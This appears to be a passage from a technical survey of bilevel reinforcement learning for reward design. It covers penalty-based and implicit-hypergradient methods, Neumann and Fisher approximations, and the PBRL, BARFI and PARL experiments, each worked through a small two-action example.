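Since V*(x) = V(x, π*(x)), a change in x affects V* directly through the reward and indirectly through the policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order, because π*(x) already maximizes the return. The gradient of V* is therefore the derivative of V(x, π) with the policy frozen at π*(x), a result known as the envelope theorem. When x enters only through the reward, this is the expected discounted sum of ∇r_x along the agent's trajectories. The gradient of the penalized objective with respect to x is

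∂f/∂x + λ{E_π*[Σ γᵗ ∇r_x(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r_x(s_t, a_t)]}.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_x is the feature vector, and the term in braces is the difference in discounted feature totals between a fully trained agent and the optimizer's current policy π. Trajectories from the two policies are enough to estimate this difference. The gradient with respect to π is an ordinary policy gradient plus the gradient of f. Neither gradient contains second derivatives or dθ*/dx.

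The penalized objective captures the agent's reaction to x through π. For a given x, let π_λ(x) be the policy that minimizes this objective. Dividing the objective by −λ shows that π_λ(x) maximizes V(x, π) − f(x, π)/λ, so it is the best response of an agent with a small extra incentive to do what the designer wants. The difference between π_λ and π* measures how easily the agent's behavior shifts, and the factor λ corrects for the small size of the incentive.

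This makes the method a finite-difference estimate with step size 1/λ, but it needs only two trained policies, regardless of the number of reward parameters.

### The example with λ = 1, 5 and 10

In the two-action example with τ = 1, minimizing the penalized objective over p gives

p_λ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(x + 1/λ − 1)).

This is the agent's best response to a reward penalty of x + 1/λ instead of x. The derivatives of V* and V with respect to x are −p* and −p, so the gradient estimate is 0.2x − λ[p*(x) − p_λ(x)]. At x = 1:

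| λ | Probability of B inside the optimizer | Gap V* − V | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | −0.031 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.005 | −0.049 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.001 | −0.050 |
| Exact best response | 0.500 | 0 | −0.050 |

Even λ = 1 gives the correct sign. But x = 1 is a favorable point, because the largest error term cancels when p* is one half. At x = 2, the true derivative is 0.203, and the estimates are 0.213 with λ = 5 and 0.208 with λ = 10. Doubling λ halves the error there, which is typical.

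Suppose the designer now minimizes the penalized objective over x as well, and then trains an agent on the resulting reward.

| λ | Chosen x | p inside the optimizer | f inside the optimizer | p after retraining | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.246 | 0.371 | 0.470 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.397 | 0.545 | 0.446 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.419 | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.594 |

With λ = 1, the chosen reward is nearly as good as the best one, but the optimizer's figures for it are far too favorable. In the optimizer's solution, the agent chooses B 25 percent of the time, but an agent trained on this reward chooses it 47 percent of the time.

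The penalized problem never overestimates the designer's loss f. The optimizer could have chosen the best response π*, which has a gap of zero, so f(x, π_λ) + λ(V* − V) cannot exceed f(x, π*). Whenever the gap is positive, π_λ has a lower loss than the agent will. A designer should therefore retrain the agent on the final reward before drawing conclusions about its behavior.

### The value penalty and the Bellman penalty

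Shen and colleagues analyze two optimality penalties. The value penalty is V*(x) − V(x, π), as above. The Bellman penalty is what the agent would lose on average by choosing only its first action from π and acting optimally from then on.

With an entropy bonus, the loss from one decision in state s is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π(·|s) from π*(·|s), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The Bellman penalty averages this loss over the starting states, while the value penalty adds it up, with discounting, over every state π visits. In the two-action example the agent makes only one decision, so the penalties are identical.

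The Bellman penalty is strongly convex in the action probabilities, while the value penalty generally is not. Computing the Bellman penalty's gradient with respect to x also involves comparing two sets of trajectories, but they differ only in how the agent picks its first action.

Suppose the absolute value of f never exceeds C/2. For the value penalty, Shen and colleagues prove that λ ≥ C/δ keeps the gap at a global minimum of the penalized problem below δ. The proof compares that minimum with any exact best response, which has no gap and an f higher by at most C, so λ times the gap cannot exceed C. In the example with x between 0 and 3, |f| is at most 1.9, so the rule gives λ = 38 to keep the gap below 0.1, although λ = 1.1 is enough. For the Bellman penalty, the rule is λ ≥ L/√(τδ), where L bounds how fast f changes with the policy. Reducing the allowed gap by a factor of 100 therefore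 requires a λ ten times as large under this rule and a hundred times as large under the first.

Solving the penalized problem solves a relaxed version of the designer's problem, in which the agent may fall short of its best return by up to δ. A global minimum of the penalized problem is a global minimum of the relaxed one. The same holds for local minima under the value penalty if θ consists of the action probabilities themselves and λ is at least a constant times L/δ. This is because a policy with a large shortfall always has a direction of improvement with a slope of at least (1 − γ) min ρ(s) times the shortfall, so the optimizer cannot get stuck there when λ is large. Softmax scores and neural networks lack this property, as the flat regions in the previous section showed.

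As with relaxed complementarity, a solution of the relaxed problem can still be a poor reward if the agent has no entropy bonus. With the bonus, Shen and colleagues show for the Bellman penalty that the optimal values of the relaxed and original problems differ by at most L√(δ/τ), a bound that grows as the temperature τ falls.

### The algorithm and its inner loop

Their algorithm, called PBRL, repeats four steps:

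1. Train a policy π̂ on the current reward until it is close to optimal.
2. Estimate the gradient of the optimality penalty, with π̂ in place of π*.
3. Multiply it by λ and add the gradient of f.
4. Move x and π one step downhill, and project them back onto their allowed ranges.

The analysis uses policy mirror descent for the first step. Each update looks for action probabilities with a high Q-value and high entropy that stay close to the previous policy. With an entropy bonus the solution is

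π_new(a|s) ∝ [π_old(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s, a))]^(1/(1 + ητ)),

where η is the step size. In the two-action example with x = 0 and τ = η = 1, an update replaces the score difference θ by (θ + 1)/2. Starting from θ = −10, where the ordinary softmax gradient had almost vanished, ten updates bring θ to within about 0.01 of the best response, θ = 1. Mirror descent converges this fast in general on entropy-regularized problems, so the number of inner updates needed grows only with the logarithm of λ²/ε, where ε is the target accuracy.

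### Experiments with small λ

In practice, Shen and colleagues used plain policy gradients with very few inner updates in two of their three experiments.

| Experiment | Problem size | λ | Inner updates per outer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game, value penalty | 100 states, 5 actions per player, 10 random games | 2 | 1 |
| Stackelberg game, Bellman penalty | same | 7 | 10 |
| Incentive design | 10 states, 5 actions per player, 5 random games | 4 | 1 |

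In the Stackelberg games, the leader's policy replaces the reward parameters. The baseline was independent policy gradient, in which each player improves its own return and ignores the other's reaction. Both penalties gave the leader a higher return than the baseline, and the value penalty gave the highest. The follower's gap fell to about zero. The theory does not explain this success, since at λ = 2 the bound C/λ on the follower's gap is as large as the leader's largest possible return.

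In the incentive-design experiment, two agents play a zero-sum game, and the designer can add a bonus of at most 0.2 to one player's reward for each combination of state and actions. The penalty here is the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy against the other. PBRL and a meta-gradient baseline both led the players to an approximate equilibrium, but the designer earned more at the one PBRL reached.

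The experiment on human feedback used three Atari games. A program with access to the true score compared pairs of 25-step segments, starting with 576 pairs and adding 16 in each round of reward learning. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, PBRL scored higher than the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which trains the reward model without accounting for how the policy will change in response, and came close to an agent trained on the true score. On Seaquest the two methods scored about the same, but PBRL trained more steadily. The weight on the outer loss, which corresponds to 1/λ, started at 0.001 and shrank during training. Shen and colleagues report that learning was very sensitive to this weight and that they tuned it until the outer loss converged stably.

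### What a large λ costs

Since the method is a finite difference with step size 1/λ, a large λ magnifies every error in the two policies. Suppose training in the example at x = 1 stops early, at p = 0.48 instead of 0.50. With λ = 1, the gradient estimate is −0.011, which still has the correct sign. With λ = 10, it is +0.15, so the designer lowers the penalty instead of raising it. The sign is correct at λ = 10 only if the inner policy is accurate to half a percentage point.

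Sampling noise grows in the same way. To estimate the slope of −0.05 with a standard error half its size, the designer needs about 700 sampled choices from each policy when λ = 1 and about 80,000 when λ = 10.

A large λ also requires small steps. The convergence theorem of Shen and colleagues limits the step size to 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p bound the curvature of f and of the optimality penalty. The number of outer steps therefore grows in proportion to λ. In the example with λ = 10, the penalized objective curves about 200 times more sharply across the set of best responses than along it. Gradient descent on x and p together needs roughly 200 steps to cover two thirds of the distance to the solution, compared with about 20 when λ = 1.

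No choice of λ can correct the error caused by a stalled inner run. If the inner run starts at the flat point from the previous section (τ = 0, x = 0, θ = −10) and stalls there, the estimated gap is zero, so the optimality penalty disappears. With the correct V*, the gradient with respect to x would be about −λ, which would push the reward penalty up toward 1.

### How many samples the method needs

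Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, turn the trade-off over λ into a bound on the number of samples. Their analysis covers continuous states and actions. For each reward, the algorithm trains one policy to maximize V and a second to maximize V − f/λ, and then uses the difference between them to update x. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared gradient of F is at most

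1/T + λ²e^(−K) + λ²/n + λ²γ^(2H)/B + 1/λ² + ε_approx

after T outer steps with K inner steps each. Here n is the number of samples used to estimate the Q-function, B the number of trajectories per gradient estimate, and H their length. The 1/λ² term is the bias from a finite λ, and the three terms with λ² are the magnified errors of the inner policies. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes λ² of order 1/ε, n and B of order 1/ε², and T of order 1/ε, for a total of about ε⁻³ samples. Halving ε requires eight times as many.

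The last term, ε_approx, is the error of the neural network that approximates the Q-function, and more samples do not reduce it. In the proof sketch it appears alongside the sampling error, which is multiplied by λ², so ε_approx may matter more at large λ than the bound suggests.

The result assumes that the designer has unbiased estimates of the gradient of the outer objective f, with bounded variance, and that V − f/λ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the policy parameters for every sufficiently large λ. Under this condition, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the maximum, which rules out flat regions far from the optimum. In the two-action example with τ = 1 and x = 0, the multiple for the return alone is at most about 0.0000002 if θ can reach −10. Gaur and colleagues also assume that every action keeps some minimum probability, which excludes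 policies like those near θ = −10.

In their experiments on a walking task and a door-opening task, Gaur and colleagues simplify the implementation by dropping V(x, π) from the optimality penalty and adding only λV*(x) to f. Taken literally, minimizing this sum favors rewards under which the agent can earn little. In the two-action example with λ = 10, it would raise the reward penalty to about 3.57 and F to 1.34, which is worse than having no penalty. They report better results with this simplified version than with PEBBLE, an established method for learning from preferences, but leave testing the full algorithm to future work.

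### Letting the entropy bonus fade

The methods so far either keep τ fixed, and so design a reward for an agent that still acts partly at random, or set τ to zero and lose smoothness. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, lower τ and raise the multiplier λ during training. They raise λ on a fixed schedule rather than search for the right value, because no finite value is correct.

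The algorithm runs in a single loop. In each iteration it takes one step in each of two copies of the environment, following a policy that tracks π* in one and a policy that tracks π_λ in the other. It then updates a value estimate for each policy, the policies themselves, and x. The steps for x are the smallest, so that the policies can keep up with the changing reward. The update to x uses λ times the difference between the two reward gradients just observed.

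After k iterations, τ has fallen in proportion to k^(−1/20) and λ has risen in proportion to k^(3/20), so over the first million iterations the temperature τ only halves and λ grows about eightfold. The schedules have to be this slow because the inner problem's Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant shrinks along with τ, which makes the policies converge more and more slowly. The resulting guarantee is weak. Reducing the squared gradient of F to ε takes about ε⁻¹⁰ samples, so halving ε takes about a thousand times as many. With τ fixed, the same algorithm takes about ε⁻³ samples.

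As τ approaches zero, the agent's policy approaches the most random of its optimal policies. In the two-action example at x = 1, this policy chooses each action half of the time. But Zeng and colleagues assume that the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy parameters is invertible at every x and every temperature, including zero. In the example with τ = 0 and x = 1, the return does not depend on the policy, so this matrix is zero and cannot be inverted. F also jumps there, from about 1.1 just below x = 1 to about 0.1 just above it. The theorem therefore does not cover the example in which the designer would most like to remove the entropy bonus.

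They tested the full method on a ten-by-ten grid, where the designer places a goal and the agent learns to reach it. The designer wants the goal near the center but also wants the agent to move mostly down and right. The full method found better goal positions than versions with a fixed high or low temperature. It also beat a method that follows only the partial derivative of f with respect to x, which stalled before reaching the minimum.

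In a second experiment, a small language model learned to write cheerful tweets from simulated preferences. The new algorithm again did better than the partial-derivative method, and better than the standard procedure of training the reward model first and then freezing it. Zeng and colleagues set τ to zero throughout that experiment, so only the grid experiment tests the fading entropy bonus.

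## Differentiating the trained policy: implicit hypergradients

The penalty method measures the agent's reaction by training a second policy with a slightly different incentive. If the first policy has converged, the second is unnecessary, because the curvature of the return around its maximum determines how far the maximum moves when the reward changes.

### From a zero gradient to a hypergradient

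Let V(x, θ) be the agent's return under r_x, entropy bonus included, for a policy with parameters θ. At the best response the policy gradient is zero:

∇_θ V(x, θ*(x)) = 0.

This is true for every x, so the total derivative of the left side with respect to x is also zero. The reward parameters enter directly through r_x and indirectly through θ*, which gives

∂²V/∂θ∂x + (∂²V/∂θ²)(dθ*/dx) = 0.

Write J for the cross derivative ∂²V/∂θ∂x, and H for −∂²V/∂θ², the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) with its sign reversed so that its eigenvalues are positive at a proper maximum. Solving for the sensitivity gives dθ*/dx = H⁻¹J, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

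∇F(x) = ∂f/∂x + JᵀH⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which this step is valid. If the policy gradient is continuously differentiable near (x, θ*) and H is invertible there, then each nearby x has exactly one stationary point near θ*, and that point moves smoothly as x changes, at the rate H⁻¹J. The theorem does not cover maxima outside this neighborhood.

In the two-action example with τ = 1, the policy gradient with respect to the score difference θ between B and A is (1 − x − θ)p(1 − p), which is zero at θ = 1 − x. Differentiating it there gives J = −p(1 − p) and H = p(1 − p), so the sensitivity is −1, meaning that each unit of reward penalty lowers the score difference by one. At x = 1, ∂f/∂θ is 0.25, so the formula gives 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, which matches the total derivative found earlier.

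The second term disappears when the designer and the agent have the same objective. Anand, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* about a related problem, in which x describes a physical system that the agent learns to operate. If the two objectives differ only by a cost that depends on x alone, ∂f/∂θ is zero at the best response, and the designer can ignore the agent's readjustment.

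Leaving the entropy bonus aside, this means that the hypergradient is zero when there is no shaping reward. The agent then trains on the task reward itself, so ∂f/∂θ is zero, and ∂f/∂x is zero as well. An implicit hypergradient can therefore repair a harmful shaping reward, but it cannot discover a helpful one when it starts with no shaping. Helpful shaping speeds up learning, and the converged policy doesn't show how long training took.

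### Estimating the factors from trajectories

The vector ∂f/∂θ is an ordinary policy gradient for the designer's objective. In reward shaping, the designer estimates it by running the trained policy, scoring the trajectories with the task reward and applying the usual formula.

The cross derivative J measures how the agent's policy gradient would change if the reward changed. Write ψ_t for ∇_θ log π(a_t|s_t), the direction in parameter space that makes the action at time t more likely. Then

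J = E[Σ_t γᵗ (ψ₀ + … + ψ_t) ∇r_x(s_t, a_t)ᵀ].

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, J relates each feature to the actions that led up to it. The agent's existing trajectories are enough to estimate J.

H is harder to estimate because its estimate contains second derivatives of the log-probabilities and products of the ψ vectors, both weighted by returns, so it becomes noisier as episodes get longer. This noise also biases the result, because H must be inverted. If H is 0.25 and its estimate is 0.15 or 0.35 with equal probability, the inverse of the estimate averages 4.76 instead of 4. Averaging many such inverses does not remove the bias. H is also large. For a network with a million weights, it has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision.

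The hypergradient can be computed without forming H. The formula requires only the vector z that solves Hz = ∂f/∂θ and the product Jᵀz, so there is one linear system to solve, however many parameters the reward has. Standard solvers use H only through products Hv with a given vector v, which automatic differentiation can compute. The program takes the inner product of the policy gradient with v and differentiates this scalar with respect to θ while holding v fixed. The result is −Hv, and obtaining it takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient. Differentiating with respect to x instead gives Jᵀv.

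A designer with a differentiable simulator can also reduce noise by differentiating the trajectory through the physics. Anand and colleagues report that their method, which does this, consistently beat Bayesian optimization and evolution strategies on networked systems with many design parameters. The approach requires a known, smooth simulator and continuous actions. The simulated trajectories must also be short, with a learned value function estimating the return after they end, because derivatives through long trajectories tend to explode or vanish.

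### When the solver stops too early

The Neumann series is the matrix version of the geometric series:

H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

The Neumann series for the inverse of H converges if all eigenvalues of H are positive and the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest of them. Each additional term requires one more product with H. In a direction with eigenvalue h, the first K terms give a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^K of the correct answer, so the series converges slowly in flat directions, where h is small.

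In the example at x = 1, H is 0.25. With η = 1, the estimated sensitivity is −(1 − 0.75^K) instead of −1.

| Neumann terms K | Estimated sensitivity dθ*/dx | Estimated hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | +0.138 |
| 5 | −0.763 | +0.009 |
| 6 | −0.822 | −0.006 |
| 10 | −0.944 | −0.036 |
| 20 | −0.997 | −0.049 |
| Exact | −1 | −0.050 |

Up to K = 5 the sign is wrong, and the designer lowers a reward penalty that should be raised. The policy is exactly optimal throughout, so more training would not help. A designer who always uses five terms ends at x ≈ 0.95, where F is 0.603 instead of the best possible 0.594. With one term, the search ends at x ≈ 0.24, where F is 0.688.

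Here the truncated series underestimates the agent's reaction, and the direct loss from the penalty outweighs the part of the reaction that the series captures. Pure reward shaping has no direct term, but the sign of the estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the agent makes eleven separate two-action choices per episode, and a single reward parameter raises the payoff of B in all of them. In ten choices the agent picks B 5 percent of the time, and the designer gains 1 whenever it does. In the eleventh it picks B half of the time, and the designer loses 1 whenever it does. A small increase in the parameter raises each probability p of picking B at the rate p(1 − p), for a net gain of 10 × 0.0475 − 0.25 = 0.225 per unit. One Neumann term with η = 1 gives −0.040, and the sign stays wrong up to K = 15, because the series converges fastest for the choice where the agent is undecided.

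A larger step size helps, but the series diverges once η exceeds 8. With η = 4, one term of the series gives the exact answer in the original example, and four terms give the correct sign with eleven choices. The conjugate gradient method needs no step size. It solves Hz = ∂f/∂θ by choosing each search direction based on the earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, it takes only as many steps as H has distinct eigenvalues, which is one in the original example and two with eleven choices. It relies on H being symmetric with positive eigenvalues, but a noisy estimate of H may have eigenvalues that are not positive.

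Solvers often add δI, a small multiple of the identity, to H. This damping keeps nearly flat directions from producing huge values of z, but it also shrinks the estimated reaction. In the example, the damped hypergradient is 0.2 − 0.0625/(0.25 + δ), which has the wrong sign for any δ above 0.0625.

### The Fisher matrix as a substitute

With an entropy bonus, H has a simpler form at the best response. The previous section described the agent's shortfall V*(x) − V(x, θ) as τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best response, added up with discounting over the states the agent visits. At the best response, each divergence and its gradient are zero. Changing θ also changes which states the agent visits, but that change multiplies a zero. Only the second derivatives of the divergences remain, and these make up the Fisher information matrix:

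H = τF, where F = E[Σ_t γᵗ ψ_t ψ_tᵀ].

In the example with τ = 1, F is p(1 − p), which equals H. The Fisher matrix contains only first derivatives and does not involve the returns, and its estimates never have negative eigenvalues.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Hypergradient Descent*, use this substitution when the inner problem fits a probability model to fixed data. Each training gradient changes the estimated Fisher matrix by an outer product, so they can update the inverse directly while the inner training runs, on a second processor if one is available. They point out that the substitution suits bilevel problems better than ordinary optimization, because a hypergradient needs the Hessian only at the inner optimum, where it equals the Fisher matrix, while an ordinary optimizer needs it along the whole path. Their guarantees assume a strongly convex inner loss and data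 that do not depend on θ. The second assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where the agent generates its own data.

*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to such an agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, x is a reward to be inferred from an expert's demonstrations, and f measures how improbable the expert's actions are under the policy trained on r_x. The paper proves that H = τF if the inner problem is solved exactly and the policy reproduces a distribution in which each trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward (realizability). Taken literally, realizability rarely holds in a random environment, since no policy can make lucky events more frequent. The argument from the agent's shortfall requires only that the policy class contain the best response, so the identity holds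 more widely than the theorem suggests.

To avoid storing F, they keep a compressed version (a sketch) built from a stream of ψ vectors. They compared the full-matrix and sketched versions of their method with a 2022 method that alternates between one policy update and one reward update. Each method had 24 hours to learn a reward, and they then trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and a linear control problem with a quadratic cost.

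| Method | CartPole: negative log-likelihood of expert actions | Linear control: same measure | Linear control: true return | Linear control: rank correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | 331 | 248 | −25.4 | 0.908 |
| Full Fisher matrix | 282 | 285 | −36.8 | 0.953 |
| Sketched Fisher matrix | 183 | 252 | −28.6 | 0.972 |

All three reached the maximum return of 500 on CartPole. On linear control, where the expert's return was −23.2, the 2022 method produced the best policy and the sketch ranked trajectories best. The savings over the full matrix were modest, at most a factor of 1.31 in memory on linear control and 1.29 in time per reward update on CartPole.

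Damping had a large but irregular effect. The final outer loss was 533 with δ = 0.001, 206 with 0.01, 428 with 0.1, 185 with 1 and 698 with 100. In a separate comparison of sketch sizes, nominally also at δ = 0.001, the loss with the full matrix was 219. These results support avoiding extreme damping, but they vary too much between runs to identify the best value.

Inverse reinforcement learning also does not require the Hessian if the expert acts in the same environment, because the hypergradient is then the difference between the agent's and the expert's discounted feature totals, divided by τ. The experiments show that the Fisher calculation works on small tasks, but reward shaping would be a more demanding test because it has no such shortcut.

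### BARFI: learning how far to trust a shaping reward

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply implicit hypergradients to shaping rewards that may be wrong. Their method, BARFI, starts from a task reward and an auxiliary reward supplied by the designer, and trains the agent on

r_x(s, a) = x₁(s, a) + x₂(s) r_task(s, a) + x₃(s) r_aux(s, a).

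The outer objective is the return on the task reward alone. Gupta and colleagues note that ignoring the auxiliary reward everywhere is already optimal for this objective, so it gives no reason to prefer informative rewards. They therefore have BARFI optimize the agent's discount factor as well, and they penalize high values. An agent that discounts heavily can do well only if its reward quickly distinguishes good actions from bad, so the penalty serves as a proxy for learning speed, which the hypergradient does not capture.

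After a warm-up of 30 to 150 episodes on the plain sum of the two rewards, BARFI repeatedly collects three new trajectories, updates the reward once, and then makes 15 policy updates on stored trajectories, starting from the previous policy. These updates treat the stored data as fixed, without correcting for the fact that older policies generated them. The policy they converge to is therefore not necessarily a best response, but the implicit formula still applies to it, and the learned reward can offset some of the bias.

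On CartPole, the helpful auxiliary reward gave 5 points whenever the agent's action matched that of a well-tuned controller and subtracted 1 otherwise. The misaligned version reversed the signs. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of 1 at the top. One auxiliary reward encouraged the rocking, and the other rewarded speed in either direction.

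| Average task return | CartPole, aligned | CartPole, misaligned | MountainCar, aligned | MountainCar, partly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI lost little when the auxiliary reward was good and almost entirely avoided the collapse when it was bad. The results in the last row are weaker evidence about potential-based shaping than they seem. Three of the four auxiliary rewards depend on the action, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover them. With a discount factor below 1, the difference formula turns a constant bonus into a small penalty at each step, which explains why the good CartPole reward failed and its opposite succeeded. The speed bonus depends only on the state, and its failure is consistent with another result from Gupta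 and colleagues, that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and so does not help a policy-gradient agent find a rare reward.

The learned weights are easiest to interpret in a grid world, where the agent earned 100 for reaching a corner and an auxiliary reward of 50 for each visit to the center. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent circled the center and never finished. BARFI learned a negative weight x₃(s) at the center, which turned the bonus into a penalty. In a second version, the auxiliary reward drew the agent back toward the start in one part of the grid and toward the goal in the other. BARFI reversed the auxiliary reward's effect near the start, so the weights can correct a reward that is wrong only in some states.

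The largest test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose task reward is forward motion and whose auxiliary reward is a penalty for effort. With the standard penalty, BARFI and the baselines all learned. When the penalty was four times as large, only the bilevel methods made progress. The policy network had only one hidden layer of 32 units, and BARFI adjusted only two reward parameters, a constant and the weight on effort. The experiment shows that the linear solve is feasible with a neural policy and continuous actions, but it does not test a reward with many parameters.

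Gupta and colleagues also ran an unrolled version, which differentiates through every inner update, on HalfCheetah. It learned about as well as BARFI, but it used more memory and computation as the number of updates grew, and they advise against it. BARFI's implicit calculation uses only the final policy, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

They tried 1, 3 and 5 terms beyond the first in the Neumann series, and between 1 and 15 updates in the inner loop. The largest values, 5 and 15, worked best on all four tasks, so the search does not show where the benefit of more computation ends. In a sensitivity analysis on the grid world with 50 runs per setting, the learning rates for the policy and the reward mattered most. The step size η was 0.0005 on three tasks and 0.001 on MountainCar. With six terms and η = 0.0005, the series corrects properly only in directions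 where the eigenvalues of H reach the hundreds. In much flatter directions it multiplies by about 0.003, as if H were a multiple of the identity. The eleven-choice example shows how this can reverse the sign of a hypergradient, though BARFI's results suggest that it rarely did so on these tasks.

### Reward models that change their own data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model affects which trajectories people will compare next, but the usual procedure treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset when it refits the reward model. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this leaves out part of the gradient. If U_x(ω) is the designer's score for trajectory ω (here, how well the reward model predicts a comparison), the derivative of its average is

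E[∇_x U_x(ω)] + E[U_x(ω) Σ_t ∇_x log π_θ*(x)(a_t|s_t)].

The standard procedure uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the agent's trajectories would change under a different reward, and Chakraborty and colleagues compute it with the implicit formula. Their algorithm takes K policy-gradient steps and then one step on the reward. On robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, it needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than existing methods to solve a task. They also prove that its error falls in proportion to 1/T over T episodes.

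The extra term can also move the agent toward trajectories whose comparisons are easy to predict, whether or not people like the trajectories, because this improves the reward model's expected accuracy. The objective may therefore need an explicit term for good behavior, which the general form of PARL allows.

### A learned reward with a known answer

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the few experiments that can compare a learned reward with the exact solution, in this case for generative models. The inner problem trains a model to produce outputs ŷ close to the observed y, with reward −(ŷ − y)ᵀU(ŷ − y) plus an entropy bonus with weight τ. The outer problem chooses the matrix U that makes the observed data most likely under the trained model. If the data are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the optimum is U* = (τ/2)Σ⁻¹. The optimal penalty on deviations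 is therefore weaker for noisier data, because a stricter penalty would make the model's predictions too narrow.

They then solved for a scale factor in U using implicit differentiation and conjugate gradients, with a neural network as the model. Starting from 1, the factor came close to the theoretical value within 100 outer steps of 50 inner updates each. This is good evidence that the solver works, although the problem has only one reward parameter and each episode is a single decision.

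The method also learned rewards for models that predict HalfCheetah's next state. On the medium-quality dataset, the negative log-likelihood was 7.96 with a plain squared-distance reward, 2.32 with the learned reward and 0.73 with direct training on the likelihood. The learned reward gave a lower squared error than direct training, 2.31 against 4.59. Benechehab and colleagues describe their quadratic form of reward as restrictive and call for larger tests.

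### Where deep reinforcement learning breaks the assumptions

Convergence is the assumption that fails most often. Deep reinforcement learning runs usually stop at a fixed budget, and BARFI makes only 15 inner updates per reward. Gupta and colleagues argue that the resulting error is bounded if training ends close enough to an optimum. In the example at x = 1, where the correct p is 0.5 and the correct hypergradient is −0.05, "close enough" covers a fair range but has a sharp edge:

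| Training stops at p | Hypergradient with the exact H at that policy | With the Fisher matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 0.6 | −0.061 | −0.040 |
| 0.8 | −0.75 | +0.040 |
| 0.85 | +0.80 | +0.073 |

Above p ≈ 0.82, the return curves upward in θ, so H is negative and the formula implies that a larger penalty makes the agent choose B more often. Just below that point, H is close to zero and the estimate is enormous. The Fisher version stays moderate but also has the wrong sign. A negative eigenvalue of H shows that the policy is not at a maximum, but the Fisher matrix never has one, so a designer who uses it has even more reason to check separately that training has converged.

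Deep networks also break the invertibility assumption, but some of these failures are harmless. In a network with rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it does not change the policy. H is zero in that direction, and so is ∂f/∂θ if f depends on θ only through the policy. Conjugate gradients and the Neumann series both start from ∂f/∂θ, so they never move in that direction and still give the right hypergradient.

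The failure is more serious when the agent has no entropy bonus. In the example with τ = 0, the policy gradient is zero for every θ when x = 1 and for no finite θ otherwise, so the implicit function theorem never applies. Gupta and colleagues recommend an entropy bonus or a penalty on the squared norm of the policy's parameters. With a penalty of (c/2)θ², the hypergradient at x = 1 is 0.2 − 0.0625/c, which is +0.14 for c = 1 and −0.43 for c = 0.1. Each value is correct for the agent trained with that penalty, so the designer should choose the regularization to match the agent that will be deployed, not for numerical convenience. BARFI's tuned settings used regularization strengths of 1 on CartPole, 0.25 on the grid world and zero on MountainCar. A truncated Neumann series returns a number even when H cannot be inverted, so the failure can go unnoticed.

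The theorem also requires that the solution be isolated and that the agent keep following it as x changes. Different random seeds can lead a deep network to quite different policies, and the best response itself can jump, as in Mirrlees's example. Starting each inner run from the previous policy, as BARFI does, keeps the agent near one solution during the search. An agent trained from scratch on the final reward may reach a different one, so the fresh training run used by Sevriukov and colleagues is a better test of a learned reward than the score of the policy trained during the search.

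A network may also be too small to represent the best response. The implicit formula remains valid for the best policy the network can represent if the solver uses the true H, but H = τF is no longer exact. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) removes the Hessian from PARL's formula by using the closed form of the entropy-regularized policy. This leaves an error unless the network can represent that policy.

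## Using the soft Bellman equation to avoid second derivatives

With an entropy bonus, the agent's optimal policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*/τ). The designer can differentiate this formula directly, without using the Hessian from the previous section.

### A Bellman equation for gradients

The exponential form comes from a trade-off within a single state. Let V*(s) be the highest value, entropy bonuses included, that the agent can reach from state s. In that state the agent picks the probabilities that maximize

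Σ π(a|s) Q*(s, a) − τ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q*(s, a) − τ log π*(a|s) must be the same for every action. Its average over actions is the maximum itself, V*(s), so the common value is V*(s) too. Rearranging gives

log π*(a|s) = [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/τ.

The probabilities sum to one, so V*(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/τ). Combined with

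Q*(s, a) = r_x(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′),

this is the soft Bellman equation. Differentiating all three formulas with respect to x gives

- ∇ log π*(a|s) = [∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s)]/τ,
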